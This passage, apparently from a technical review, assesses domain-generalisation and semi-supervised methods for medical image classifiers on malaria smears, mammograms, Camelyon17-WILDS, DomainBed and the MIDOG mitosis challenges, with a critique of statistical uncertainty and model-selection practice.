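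With β = 1 and a given code, the sum is largest when the classifier's probabilities follow Bayes' rule, meaning q(y | z_y) is proportional to p(y) p(z_y | y). In the example above, if the classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives a cell at 1 a 98% probability of infection. If the classifier gives it only 70%, training pushes it towards 98%. But if the encoder has put an uninfected cell at 1, the same training step makes the classifier more confident in a wrong answer.

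The unlabelled cells also train the patient encoder and the decoder. If those cells have an unfamiliar stain, DIVA can learn to represent it in z_d, so a similar stain in the next patient's cells should affect z_y less.

### Ten patients from one hospital

Ilse and colleagues used 5,922 cells from ten patients. They trained on nine patients, tested on the tenth, and repeated this until each patient had been the test patient, so no slide contributed cells to both the training and test sets. They ran the whole experiment five times. The table gives the AUC averaged over the ten test patients.

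| Method | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| DIVA | 0.958 |
| Domain-adversarial training | 0.954 |
| Ordinary training | 0.952 |

The differences are within the standard error. Ilse and colleagues describe DIVA as an improvement on recent methods, but these averages don't establish that for malaria cells.

Scores varied far more between patients than between methods. All three methods scored between 0.82 and 0.83 on the hardest patient, while DIVA averaged about 0.97 on the other nine. That gap is roughly 25 times DIVA's lead over ordinary training, and neither DIVA nor domain-adversarial training narrowed it much.

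Ilse and colleagues chose patients with similar class proportions, so the results don't show how DIVA copes with prevalence shift.

Infected cells probably made up most of the data. *Hierarchical Variational Auto-Encoding for Unsupervised Domain Generalization* (Sun and Buettner, 2021) gives cell counts for four groups of patients from the NIH set, with about 69 uninfected cells per patient in each group. If the ten patients in the DIVA test fit this pattern, about 88% of their cells were infected, and a program that called every cell infected would have been about 88% accurate.

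Such a program would not get a high AUC, though AUC also takes no account of the decision threshold. Ilse and colleagues calculated it separately for each test patient, so DIVA could rank each patient's cells well even if no single threshold worked for all patients.

### The patient with the pink stain

The semi-supervised experiment used a test patient whose cells had an unusual pink stain. One other patient's cells looked similar. Ilse and colleagues trained DIVA without the second patient's cells, then with those cells but not their labels, and then with both the cells and the labels.

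| Cells from the similar patient | AUC on the pink-stained test patient |
|---|---|
| None | 0.719 |
| Unlabelled | 0.794 |
| Labelled | 0.933 |

For this patient, adding labelled cells with the right stain to the training data raised the AUC by 0.214, and adding unlabelled ones raised it by 0.075, about a third as much. Both gains are much larger than DIVA's average lead of 0.006 over ordinary training in the supervised test.

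This is reasonable evidence that unlabelled cells can help, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. If the test patient had about 69 uninfected cells, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about ±0.05 around the AUC of 0.794. The differences between the three versions of DIVA are somewhat more certain than that interval suggests, because all three were tested on the same cells. But the result could be different for another patient, and testing more cells from this patient would not rule that out.

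Ilse and colleagues also chose the unlabelled patient because that patient's cells resembled the test patient's. They could only do this by looking at the test patient's images, so the target domain wasn't completely unseen. A clinic could do something similar by collecting unlabelled smears from its own earlier patients, who would usually share the test patient's stain and microscope. The experiment is better evidence for that use than for adding unlabelled smears from an arbitrary hospital, which might not include the right stain.

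Even with the unlabelled cells, DIVA's AUC of 0.794 means it wrongly ranked about one in five pairs of infected and uninfected cells. That error rate is far too high for finding rare parasites in a patient's blood.

### DIVA on "virtual hospitals"

Sun and Buettner later tested DIVA on the same malaria set, but with groups of patients as domains. They grouped patients by the first characters of their ID numbers and called each group a virtual hospital. Three groups of ten patients supplied the training data, and a fourth group of 90 patients, with 14,190 cells, served as the test set. In each of 20 repetitions, they sampled 20% of the training groups' images, or about 1,070 cells.

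| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| DIVA | 0.83 ± 0.06 |
| Ordinary training on the pooled cells | 0.84 ± 0.05 |
| MatchDG | 0.85 ± 0.09 |
| HDUVA | 0.87 ± 0.05 |
| HDUVA without z_x | 0.88 ± 0.05 |

MatchDG looks for similar images of the same class in different domains and gives them similar features. HDUVA, Sun and Buettner's own method, is a variant of DIVA that infers the domain structure from the images and needs no domain labels. These figures aren't comparable with the earlier AUCs, but they again show no advantage for DIVA over ordinary training.

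Sun and Buettner blame the domain labels. DIVA receives one label for ten patients whose stains may differ, so it can't infer a cell's stain from the label. They illustrated the problem with coloured handwritten digits, mixing two colour schemes in each domain. When they kept z_d fixed and changed z_y, DIVA should have drawn different digits in the same colours. Instead, it sometimes produced a blur or changed the background colour, which suggests that z_y contained some of the colour information.

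Real hospitals would probably cause the same difficulty, because staining varies from day to day within a laboratory. But the virtual hospitals' smears all came from Chittagong, and patients with similar ID numbers don't necessarily share a stain. Sun and Buettner were also promoting a rival method and ran DIVA with recommended settings, so careful tuning might have improved DIVA's score.

It is also unclear how much DIVA's separate codes contribute to its accuracy. Ilse and colleagues say in the notes to their published code that DIVA still works without z_d. The simpler version is easier to train but harder to interpret. HDUVA likewise did no worse without z_x.

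### DIVA on mammograms

Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) ran a test closer to clinical use, on breast X-rays, in *Domain Invariant Model with Graph Convolutional Network for Mammogram Classification*. They used one public collection, DDSM, and three private ones from different hospitals with different X-ray machines. Each method had to classify a mass that radiologists had already located as benign or malignant. They trained each method on three collections and tested it on the fourth. The last row shows the results of ordinary training on images from the test collection itself, with different patients in the training and test sets.

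| Method | Private 1 | Private 2 | Private 3 | DDSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.822 | 0.758 | 0.735 | 0.779 |
| Domain-adversarial training | 0.857 | 0.811 | 0.781 | 0.813 |
| DIVA | 0.865 | 0.809 | 0.784 | 0.813 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 0.889 | 0.830 | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Ordinary training on the test collection | 0.888 | 0.847 | 0.776 | 0.847 |

On all four collections, DIVA had a higher AUC than ordinary training, by 0.044 on average. This gain is about two-thirds of the AUC gap between ordinary training on other collections and ordinary training on the test collection. This is the best evidence that DIVA can help with images from a new hospital.

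This evidence is still limited. Each test set contained only 70 to 147 masses, from 33 to 75 patients. Wang and colleagues averaged ten runs but don't report how much the runs varied. They also had little reason to tune DIVA well, because they were introducing their own method, which had the highest average AUC, 0.893. Domain-adversarial training almost matched DIVA, as it had on the malaria cells, and it doesn't need a decoder.

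Results can also depend heavily on a method's settings. Sun, Feistner and colleagues benchmarked domain-generalisation methods on sketches of everyday objects and found that ordinary training remained competitive and that some settings made training fail altogether.

### A later argument from DIVA's developers

Two of DIVA's developers soon turned to accidental correlations between domain and label, a problem that the malaria test had avoided. Such correlations arise when, for example, one hospital contributes most of the infected smears. In *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions*, Ilse, Tomczak and Forré (2020) argue that many domain-generalisation methods don't explicitly account for these correlations, and show that in the worst case the methods can make a network ignore the wrong features.

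Their alternative is to alter the training images in ways that hide the domain. They start with a list of simple changes, such as rotations and shifts in brightness or hue. For each change, they train a network to recognise the domain from the altered images. They then select the change that makes the domain hardest to recognise, plus any others that hide it about as well, and train the diagnostic classifier on images altered in those ways. They report that this beat several domain-generalisation methods on three benchmarks.

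The procedure measures how well a change hides the domain, but not whether it also hides the disease. Ilse, Tomczak and Forré acknowledge that they usually can't check this in practice. In malaria smears, large random changes in hue would help to hide the laboratory's stain, but they could also make the colour contrast between a parasite's nucleus and its body less useful to the classifier.

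## Do domain-generalisation methods beat ordinary training on images from new hospitals?

Domain-generalisation methods mostly don't beat ordinary training on images from new hospitals. In large comparisons where every method had the same networks, data and tuning, training objectives such as CORAL and IRM have rarely beaten ordinary training in unseen domains and have sometimes done much worse. The main exception is stain augmentation, which keeps the ordinary objective and changes only the training images.

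### Camelyon17-WILDS

Koh and colleagues built the Camelyon17-WILDS benchmark from 50 lymph-node slides of breast cancer patients, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. Pathologists had outlined the tumours. Koh's team cut the slides into patches of 96 by 96 pixels and labelled a patch positive if its central 32 by 32 pixels contained any tumour. They kept equal numbers of positive and negative patches for each hospital, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

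The benchmark has 302,436 training patches from three hospitals, 34,904 validation patches from a fourth, and 85,054 test patches from a fifth. Another 33,560 patches from the three training hospitals are used to measure accuracy at known hospitals. Koh and colleagues chose the fifth hospital for testing because its patches looked the most distinctive, so the benchmark tests a harder case than a typical new hospital.

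They trained a standard image network (DenseNet-121) from scratch ten times with each method, using a different random seed each time. They chose the settings and when to stop training by accuracy on images from the validation hospital. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation across seeds in brackets.

| Tested on | Ordinary training | Group DRO | IRM | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
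| Test hospital | 70.3% (6.4) | 68.4% (7.3) | 64.2% (8.1) | 59.5% (7.7) |
| Validation hospital | 84.9% (3.1) | 85.5% (2.2) | 86.2% (1.4) | 86.2% (1.4) |
| Training hospitals | 93.2% (5.2) | 93.7% (5.2) | 91.6% (7.7) | 95.4% (3.6) |

Ordinary training scored 23 points lower on the test hospital than on the known hospitals, and all three specialised methods had larger drops. On the test hospital, CORAL scored 10.8 points below ordinary training. That gap is more than three times its standard error, so the choice of seeds is unlikely to explain it. IRM's 6.1-point deficit is less certain, and group DRO's 1.9-point deficit could easily be chance.

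CORAL did badly even though every hospital in the benchmark has the same share of positive cases. Forcing features to match is known to cause errors when those shares differ. The penalty wasn't excessive either, since tuning selected the weakest available penalty for both CORAL and IRM, which is the closest to ordinary training.

The 23-point loss is probably an overestimate, because the patches that measure accuracy at the training hospitals come from the same 30 slides as the training patches. A slide-disjoint split would prevent this leakage. In a cleaner check, Koh and colleagues moved one of the test hospital's ten slides, which held roughly 5,000 patches (about 6% of the test patches), into the training set and tested on the other nine. Accuracy on those nine slides rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, so at least 12 points of the loss came from unfamiliarity with the hospital rather than from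 harder images. Labelling one slide from the new hospital helped far more than any of the three special objectives.

Another dataset in the same collection, RxRx1-WILDS, can be used to test whether these methods only need more domains. It contains fluorescence images of human cells from 51 batches of experiments at one company's laboratory, and the classifier must identify which of 1,139 genetic treatments the cells received. With 33 batches for training, ordinary training reached 29.9% accuracy on new batches, compared with 28.4% for CORAL, 23.0% for group DRO and 8.2% for IRM. Adding images from the test batches to the training set raised the accuracy of ordinary training to 39.8%, so higher accuracy on those batches was possible. Koh and colleagues point out that the batches contain four different types of cell, which methods that treat every batch alike may handle badly.

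### Ten seeds, ten different accuracies

The networks averaged for each method on Camelyon17-WILDS differed only in their random seeds, but with ordinary training their results at the test hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 points. Koh and colleagues found that some networks did well at both known and new hospitals, but that nobody could reliably identify them using data from the training and validation hospitals.

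When accuracy varies this much between runs, selective reporting can make a method look much better than it is. If accuracies follow a bell curve, the best of ten runs lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. That is about 80% for ordinary training, 10 points above its mean, and about 71% for CORAL. A paper that compared its best CORAL run with an average run of ordinary training would report a small improvement, even though CORAL is 11 points worse on average. Koh and colleagues require ten seeds for entries on this dataset's leaderboard, compared with three for the other datasets.

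Varying the seed also doesn't show how much accuracy varies between hospitals, which matters most to a clinic. All ten networks were tested on the same ten slides from one hospital. Accuracy was 15 points higher at the validation hospital than at the test hospital, though neither had supplied training images, so a sixth hospital could give a very different result.

### Stain augmentation on the same benchmark

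Randomising stain colours produced far larger gains on Camelyon17-WILDS. In *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) raised accuracy at the test hospital from a previous best of 75.3% to 90.5%. They used stain colour jitter, an augmentation that randomly changes each image's haematoxylin and eosin colours.

According to Gao and colleagues, this works better than trying to remove every difference between hospitals because some differences are useful. At two of the three training hospitals, most patients had an earlier stage of cancer, while nearly half of those at the third had a later stage, and stage is related to what a tumour looks like. A method that removes everything specific to a hospital therefore also removes some of what identifies a tumour. Stain colour also varies between hospitals but doesn't indicate disease, so it is the feature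 to randomise.

Gao and colleagues analyse a linear model in which each hospital has its own typical values for certain features, some useful and some not. If there are fewer training hospitals than such features, the useless ones will appear to carry information. For example, if the third of three training hospitals has more advanced cancers, its shade of pink will be linked to them. A million more patches from the same three hospitals wouldn't break that link, but random recolouring does. Gao and colleagues prove that, in the linear model, targeted augmentation lowers the expected error at new hospitals and lets a model generalise from fewer training hospitals. Rosenfeld and colleagues had shown that IRM can need more training hospitals than there are unstable features. Random recolouring addresses the same problem by reducing the number of unstable features.

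The patch sampling may also have favoured jitter. Gao and colleagues note that stain colour correlates with the label in the training set. Each hospital has equal numbers of tumour and normal patches, so this correlation must arise within hospitals, probably because slides with large tumours supply most of the tumour patches. Jitter recolours every image separately, so it may weaken a colour shortcut that operates between slides. CORAL, IRM and group DRO compare whole hospitals and may miss it.

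The 90.5% result depends on knowing what kind of shift to expect. Earlier work had identified staining as the main difference between these hospitals. The benchmark therefore has one leaderboard for general-purpose methods, where colour augmentation and pretrained networks are banned, and another where they are allowed. That separation makes sense for research on algorithms, but a laboratory that wants an accurate classifier has no reason to ignore what it knows about stains. It still can't count on a gain of 15 points if its images differ mainly in focus or in the type of disease.

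Other experiments support stain augmentation. *Structure-Preserving Multi-Domain Stain Color Augmentation using Style-Transfer with Disentangled Representations* (2021) describes HistAuGAN, a network that redraws a patch in the stain style of another centre. A tumour classifier trained on the redrawn patches did better at every Camelyon17 centre outside its training data than classifiers trained with geometric changes or ordinary colour changes. Its precision–recall score, which measures how well it ranks tumour patches above normal ones, also varied less between centres, with a standard deviation of 0.08, against 0.14 with colour changes and 0.22 with geometric ones.

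Jahanifar and colleagues compared stain augmentation with a wider range of methods. They ran 1,260 experiments on 28 methods, using small patches from the dataset of the 2022 mitosis detection challenge and leaving out each of five domains in turn. Ordinary training with stain augmentation came first, closely followed by two special training objectives. Representation self-challenging (RSC), which hides the features a network relies on most so that it has to learn others, had an F1 score of 75.7%. Empirical quantile risk minimisation (EQRM), which aims for good performance in most domains instead of on average, had 75.2%. IGA, one of the gradient-matching methods, had the lowest accuracy and F1 score.

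Later methods often include stain augmentation, which makes it harder to judge what the rest of the method contributes. For example, *Consistency Regularization for Domain Generalization with Logit Attribution Matching* (2023) uses the jitter of Gao and colleagues to create its altered images for Camelyon. It is fairer to compare such a method with ordinary training that uses the same jitter than with the 70.3% that ordinary training achieves without it.

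All of this evidence comes from tissue stained with H&E. Malaria smears use Giemsa, whose colours don't separate as neatly into amounts of two dyes, so the size of the benefit for those images is unknown.

### DomainBed

Before WILDS appeared, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had found that ordinary training was hard to beat. Their test program, DomainBed, runs every method on the same datasets with the same networks and the same tuning budget. The datasets contain digits, drawings and photographs, not medical images. In the 2021 version, they trained 58,000 models to compare fourteen methods on seven datasets. No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average under any of their three rules for selecting models, and none of the improvements was statistically significant. CORAL had the highest average, and they advise practitioners to use either CORAL or ordinary training. But CORAL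 came last on Camelyon17-WILDS, so a method's rank on one benchmark is evidently a poor guide to its rank on another.

Ordinary training also did better in DomainBed than many published results for specialised methods. On rotated handwritten digits, it reached 98.0% accuracy, compared with the 97.2% published for DIVA. This is partly because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a stronger baseline than earlier papers, with a larger network (ResNet-50) and careful tuning. For the rotated digits, they also divided the full dataset among the domains instead of reusing the same 1,000 digits in each, which gave the network more examples to learn from. They accept that the specialised methods might also improve with these changes.

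However, ordinary training in DomainBed includes data augmentation. On every dataset except the digits, all methods trained on images with random crops, flips and colour changes, and a tenth of the images were turned greyscale. The baseline therefore already had some of the benefit that a specialised objective might have added. Tuning can also set the penalties in most specialised methods close to zero, which makes them nearly the same as ordinary training. A near-tie therefore shows that a penalty didn't help, but a strong penalty could still have done harm.

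### Choosing a model without the new hospital's labels

Every method has settings, such as the strength of a penalty or the number of training steps, and a developer has to choose them without knowing how well the resulting model will perform at the new hospital. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz consider a method incomplete if it has no rule for making this choice. In DomainBed, they drew 20 random combinations of settings for each method and test domain. They then chose among the resulting models in three ways: by accuracy on held-out images from the training domains, by accuracy on each training domain when it was left out of training, and by accuracy on labelled images from the test domain, which is called oracle selection.

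The table gives results from the 2020 version, in which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared nine methods on seven datasets. It shows two of the datasets and the average of all seven. The coloured digits are an artificial dataset in which colour predicts the class, but the relationship changes between domains. The wildlife photographs come from cameras in different places.

| Dataset and method | Spare training images | Leave one domain out | Oracle selection |
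|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, ordinary training | 52.0% | 34.2% | 58.5% |
| Coloured digits, IRM | 51.8% | 36.3% | 70.2% |
| Wildlife, ordinary training | 47.2% | 46.2% | 52.7% |
| Wildlife, IRM | 47.9% | 44.0% | 50.9% |
| Average of seven, ordinary training | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| Average of seven, IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |

The coloured digits show why model selection is so difficult. With oracle selection, IRM beat ordinary training by nearly 12 points, so at least some of its 20 candidates had learned to rely less on colour. The advantage disappeared when models were selected on spare training images. Colour helps to predict the class in the training domains, so a network that uses it scores higher on those images than one that ignores it, and is selected. Similarly, if a phone's colour cast predicts infection at all the training hospitals, a model that uses it will score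 higher in validation there.

Oracle selection can also make a worse method look better. On the wildlife photographs, IRM with oracle selection scored 50.9%, which is 3.7 points above the 47.2% of ordinary training tuned on spare training images. When both methods use oracle selection, IRM is 1.8 points behind. A paper makes the same unfair comparison if it tunes its own method on the test hospital and copies the baseline's score from an earlier publication. Readers often can't tell, because many papers don't explain how they chose their settings.

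For ordinary training, oracle selection added an average of 2.3 points in the 2021 version. The benefit can be larger in medical imaging, where Xiong and colleagues found a 6.4-point gap for domain adaptation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also limited their oracle to one check of each combination of settings, at the end of training. A researcher who checks test accuracy after every round of training and keeps the best round has many more chances of a lucky result.

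It is less clear which rule is better for a developer who has no labels from the new hospital. In DomainBed, ordinary training did 3.2 points worse on average when validated on a left-out domain than on spare images from the training domains, but about 80% of that difference comes from the coloured digits. Koh and colleagues found that validation on a separate domain did as well as or better than validation on the training domains. They suggest this is because the WILDS domains are more numerous and more alike than those in DomainBed, where a network might have to recognise cartoons after training on photographs. Hospitals are more like the WILDS domains, so setting one aside for validation is probably worth the loss of its training images.

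Even choosing a method by its score at the validation hospital would have misled a developer on Camelyon17-WILDS. CORAL and IRM each scored 86.2% there, ahead of ordinary training at 84.9%, but they were the two worst methods at the test hospital.

### Mitosis detection on new scanners and tumours

Public challenges avoid some of these problems because the organisers withhold the test images and labels. In the MIDOG (mitosis domain generalisation) challenges, entrants submit programs that find mitotic figures, the dividing cells that pathologists count to judge how aggressive a tumour is. The organisers rank the entries by F1 score.

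The first MIDOG challenge, in 2021, tested programs on images from unseen scanners. The training set had 200 image tiles of human breast cancer, and the organisers labelled the tiles from three scanners. One entry, *Domain Adaptive Cascade R-CNN for MItosis DOmain Generalization (MIDOG) Challenge* (2021), used stain normalisation as augmentation. For each training image, it randomly picked one of two normalisation techniques and a target colour from the range found in the training set. The aim was to expose the detector to many stain styles, since converting every image to a single style may not help with a stain it has never encountered.

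In 2022, the organisers provided training images from six domains and tested nine teams on ten others, which differed in tumour type, laboratory, scanner and sometimes species. The best F1 was 0.764, according to *Domain generalization across tumor types, laboratories, and species* (2023). Performance fell by small but statistically significant amounts when the test images had a species (cats), a tumour cell shape (spindle) or a scanner that was missing from the training set.

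Both challenges used only "hotspots", areas that a pathologist had picked for their many mitotic figures and good image quality. *Mitosis Detection in the Wild* (Aubreville, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2025 challenge, which added other areas because software that reads whole slides has to work without this selection. The test set covers 122 human, dog and cat patients with twelve types of tumour. Almost every patient has a hotspot, a randomly chosen area and a "challenging" area full of things that resemble mitotic figures, such as dying cells, ink and folds in the tissue. The table gives the averages for the fourteen ranked teams.

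| | Hotspots | Random areas | Challenging areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.735 | 0.638 | 0.479 |
| Sensitivity | 68.2% | 68.5% | 66.2% |
| Positive predictive value | 80.5% | 61.4% | 40.0% |

The detectors found about the same share of mitotic figures everywhere, but the share of their detections that were wrong rose from about 20% in hotspots to 60% in challenging areas. Aubreville and colleagues attribute the increase to a lack of variety in the training data and conclude that developers shouldn't use such detectors on whole slides without validating them on wider areas.

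Part of the loss in random areas may occur simply because mitotic figures are rarer there. If a hotspot contains 100 of them, a detector with the average rates finds 68 and raises about 16 false alarms. If the detector behaves the same way in a random area of the same size that contains 40 figures, it finds about 27 and again raises 16 false alarms. Its positive predictive value then drops to about 63%, close to the observed 61%. Prevalence alone can't so easily explain the loss in the challenging areas, because the organisers chose those areas for their lookalikes.

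A team's F1 in hotspots was a poor guide to its F1 in challenging areas. The correlation was only 0.36, which isn't distinguishable from zero with fourteen teams. Results also depended heavily on the tumour, with a median F1 of 0.808 for one dog cancer and 0.444 for human glioblastoma, a brain tumour with only 36 mitotic figures in the test set. The labels are also uncertain, so even an excellent detector wouldn't score close to 1. The first two pathologists agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and a third settled their disagreements.

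The best overall F1 was 0.740. This can't be compared directly with the 2022 score of 0.764, because the later test includes the harder areas. The winning program combined three large networks totalling 381 million parameters. The runner-up reached 0.722 with a single network of 20 million parameters. The organisers' own reference detector, an older design trained on the standard public dataset, scored 0.688 and would have tied for tenth place.

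More varied training data may have mattered more than any special training objective. The top seven teams all added two public datasets with labels across whole slides, while the three teams that used only the standard dataset finished eighth, thirteenth and fourteenth. This is only a correlation, because the entries also differed in many other ways. Aubreville and colleagues' description of the methods covers network designs, training data and ways of combining predictions, but none of the alignment penalties used in academic benchmarks.

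The organisers also tested two popular techniques by switching them off in the submitted programs. Ensembling, which combines the predictions of several networks, raised F1 by an average of 1.5 points in the six detection entries that used it. The gain was 1.4 points in hotspots and 2.2 in challenging areas, so it was larger on less familiar images. Test-time augmentation, which averages predictions over altered copies of the same image, added only 0.3 points, although three of the top five teams used it. In a second contest, which involved separating normal from abnormal mitotic figures, ensembling added about 1.3 points. The winner used a single large pretrained network and reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for the two classes) of 90.8%, compared with 82.7% for the reference classifier.

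### Where the specialised methods have helped

Koh and colleagues point out that the benchmarks often test special objectives outside their intended use. CORAL comes from domain adaptation, and group DRO is meant for groups that are already in the training data. Their results support this point for group DRO. On a dataset of online comments, where the goal was to classify comments about every demographic group accurately, group DRO raised accuracy for the worst group from 56.0% to 70.0%. CORAL and IRM also beat ordinary training there, but Koh and colleagues attribute this to the model being shown more examples from the small groups. The medical equivalent would be a hospital network that wants one model to work at all its existing sites, including the smallest. That is a useful goal, but a different one from making a model work at a new hospital.

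The mammogram study by Wang, Li and colleagues is more directly relevant, because IRM, domain-adversarial training and DIVA all beat ordinary training on all four test collections. Such consistent results are less likely to be luck than a single high score, but the study was small and its ranking still needs a larger independent test.

RSC came close to stain augmentation in the mitosis benchmark. Its published accuracy on PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, was 87.8%, compared with 85.5% for ordinary training in DomainBed. But when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran fourteen methods, including RSC, under equal conditions, RSC's average accuracy was at most one point above that of ordinary training.

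Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz checked whether 20 random combinations of settings were too few for methods with extra settings to tune, and found that more trials didn't improve the results significantly. They raise a stronger objection themselves, which is that their datasets are unrealistic. They ask why anyone would expect a network to classify cartoons after seeing only photographs, when collecting a few labelled cartoons would be easier, and they suggest medical images from different hospitals as a better test.

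IRM's result on the coloured digits shows that a special training objective can help a great deal when a shortcut changes between domains, but the developer needed labelled images from the test domain to pick the right model. A hospital with such images can also add them to the training set. On Camelyon17-WILDS, adding one labelled slide improved the result of ordinary training by 12 points.

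## How much do unlabelled images help when labels are scarce?

Unlabelled images from the new hospital can raise accuracy considerably, but most methods for using them have done no better than ordinary training, and some have done worse. Using these images is attractive because a clinic can photograph hundreds of smears in a few days, while an expert needs much longer to mark the parasites. Much of the improvement that papers attribute to unlabelled images comes from data augmentation or a better network.

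### How a network learns from images without labels

Pseudo-labelling, also known as self-training, uses a model's own predictions as labels:

1. Train a classifier f on the labelled images.
2. Run it on the unlabelled images and record its predicted class and confidence for each.
3. Keep the predictions whose confidence exceeds a cut-off, and treat them as correct labels.
4. Train on the labelled and pseudo-labelled images together, then return to step 2.

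With n labelled images x and m unlabelled images u, the loss is

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λ (1/m) Σ wⱼ ℓ(f(uⱼ), ŷⱼ)

where ŷⱼ is the pseudo-label, wⱼ is 1 if its confidence passes the cut-off and 0 otherwise, and λ sets how much the unlabelled images count. This can work if the classifier already gets the easy cells at a new clinic right. Those cells then become training examples in the clinic's own stain, which may help the classifier to recognise harder ones.

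FixMatch adds augmentation by making two altered copies of each unlabelled image, one slightly changed (for example, flipped) and one heavily changed in colour or shape. The prediction for the first copy becomes the pseudo-label for the second. If the network is 97% confident that a flipped cell is infected, it is trained to classify the same cell as infected after a large colour change, so a network that relied on colour would have a high loss.

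In Noisy Student, a "teacher" network trains on the labelled images until it stops improving, then labels the unlabelled ones. A "student" network trains to completion on both sets with strong augmentation and becomes the next teacher. The pseudo-labels therefore stay fixed during each round of training, whereas FixMatch and basic pseudo-labelling recompute them for every batch.

In self-supervised pretraining, the network first learns from a task whose answers come from the images themselves, then trains on the labelled images. In SwAV, for example, the network sorts images into clusters and learns to put differently altered copies of the same image into the same cluster. Pretraining uses no predicted diagnoses, so it can't spread wrong ones, but the clusters may still reflect stain or camera.

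### How wrong pseudo-labels reinforce themselves

Pseudo-labelling, which trains a classifier on its own predictions for unlabelled images, can make it more confident in its mistakes. Suppose a classifier uses only whether a cell is dark or pale. At the original laboratory, 95 of 100 dark cells were infected, so it gives every dark cell a 95% probability of infection. A new clinic uses a stronger stain, and all of its 1,000 unlabelled cells look dark, though only 100 are infected. If the classifier labels all 1,000 as infected and is retrained on those labels, the probability it gives dark cells rises above 95%, even though 900 of the labels are wrong.

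With a cut-off of 90%, the classifier labels all 1,000 cells as infected and then trains on those labels. The table shows what it learns about dark cells and what it would have learned from correct labels.

| Training data | Dark cells labelled infected | Dark cells labelled uninfected | Probability of infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original laboratory | 95 | 5 | 95% |
| With 1,000 pseudo-labelled cells | 1,095 | 5 | 99.5% |
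| With the same cells, correctly labelled | 195 | 905 | 18% |

After one round, 900 of the classifier's 1,000 new labels are wrong, and its confidence has risen. Further rounds only repeat the error. A 99% confidence cut-off would have excluded these cells in the first round, but then the classifier would have learned nothing from them.

Real networks use many features, and some may still work at the new clinic and keep most pseudo-labels correct. But filtering pseudo-labels by confidence works poorly if the network is overconfident on unfamiliar images. Igwezeke's network was right only about half the time on Ugandan images, yet its average confidence on them would have passed a 90% cut-off.

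### Unlabelled patches from the Camelyon17 hospitals

In *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) tested these methods under equal conditions. Their update, WILDS 2.0, adds unlabelled data to eight of the ten WILDS datasets. For Camelyon17-WILDS, they took a total of 2,999,307 patches from 90 slides at each of the five hospitals, using only slides that had not supplied labelled patches.

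The only unlabelled images used in the experiments were the 600,030 patches from hospital 5, the test hospital. The labelled patches for training and tuning were the same as in the original benchmark. Because the methods had access to images from the test hospital, this is domain adaptation. The experiments also included CORAL and domain-adversarial training, which this time aligned the labelled patches with the unlabelled ones. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation across seeds in brackets.

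| Method | Test hospital | Training hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no augmentation | 70.8% (7.2) | 85.8% (1.9) |
| Ordinary training | 82.0% (7.4) | 90.6% (1.2) |
| CORAL | 77.9% (6.6) | 90.4% (0.9) |
| Domain-adversarial training | 68.4% (9.2) | 86.9% (2.2) |
| Pseudo-labelling | 67.7% (8.2) | 91.3% (1.3) |
| FixMatch | 71.0% (4.9) | 91.3% (1.1) |
| Noisy Student | 86.7% (1.7) | 93.2% (0.5) |
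| SwAV pretraining | 91.4% (2.0) | 92.3% (0.4) |

Every method below the first row used the same augmentation, which included random colour changes and hid part of each patch. Augmentation alone, with no unlabelled images, raised the accuracy of ordinary training by 11.2 points. That is more than half of SwAV's 20.6-point gain over the first row and 70% of Noisy Student's gain. The unlabelled patches and the methods that used them added the remaining 9.4 points for SwAV and 4.7 for Noisy Student. With ten seeds per method, as the benchmark requires, SwAV's lead over augmented ordinary training is about four times its standard error and Noisy Student's is about twice, so SwAV's lead is much better established.

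Better augmentation might have achieved nearly as much. Gao and colleagues later reached 90.5% on the same test hospital by training with random stain colours and no images from that hospital. A laboratory that can describe how stains vary may therefore not need 600,000 unlabelled patches, though SwAV does not require anyone to know in advance what will differ.

SwAV and Noisy Student also made the results more consistent between random seeds. The standard deviation of accuracy at the test hospital was 7.4 points with ordinary training, 2.0 with SwAV and 1.7 with Noisy Student. With either method, a developer who can train only one model has a much better chance of getting a good one.

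### Why four of the methods did harm

CORAL, domain-adversarial training, basic pseudo-labelling and FixMatch all scored lower than ordinary training with the same augmentation. Programming errors are an unlikely explanation, because when Sagawa and colleagues ran the methods on a standard test that moves from photographs to sketches, all except CORAL beat ordinary training. They suspect that recomputing pseudo-labels for every batch from the start of training hurts performance, since FixMatch did this and the otherwise similar Noisy Student did not.

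Class proportions probably contributed too. The labelled patches are half tumour and half normal, but the unlabelled ones are a random sample, and about 95% of the patches in a slide are normal. Suppose a network is 82% accurate on both classes. Among 1,000 unlabelled patches, it would label 41 of the 50 tumour patches and 171 of the 950 normal ones as tumour, so about 81% of its tumour pseudo-labels would be wrong. A confidence cut-off would remove some of these errors, but perhaps not most. Noisy Student improved with the same unlabelled patches, so class proportions can't be the whole explanation.

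The mismatch also makes some errors unavoidable for CORAL and domain-adversarial training. In the earlier example, with shares of 50% and 5%, a network with perfectly aligned features and no errors on the labelled patches could reach at most about 76% accuracy on a balanced test set from the test hospital.

Outside Camelyon17, the only clear success was on satellite images of land use, where Noisy Student raised accuracy in the worst region from 34.8% to 37.8%. Ordinary training with the true labels of the "unlabelled" images reached 58.7%, so Noisy Student achieved only a small part of the possible gain.

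Unlabelled images from places other than the target were even less useful. The wildlife dataset has 819,120 unlabelled photographs from 3,215 cameras, none of which were used for testing. Ordinary training had an average F1 score of 32.2, and no method that used these photographs without labels scored higher. Training on them with their true labels raised the score to 44.0, so the photographs contained useful information. A malaria laboratory that collects unlabelled smears from many other clinics could have the same difficulty. The unlabelled malaria cells that improved DIVA came from a patient whose stain resembled the test patient's.

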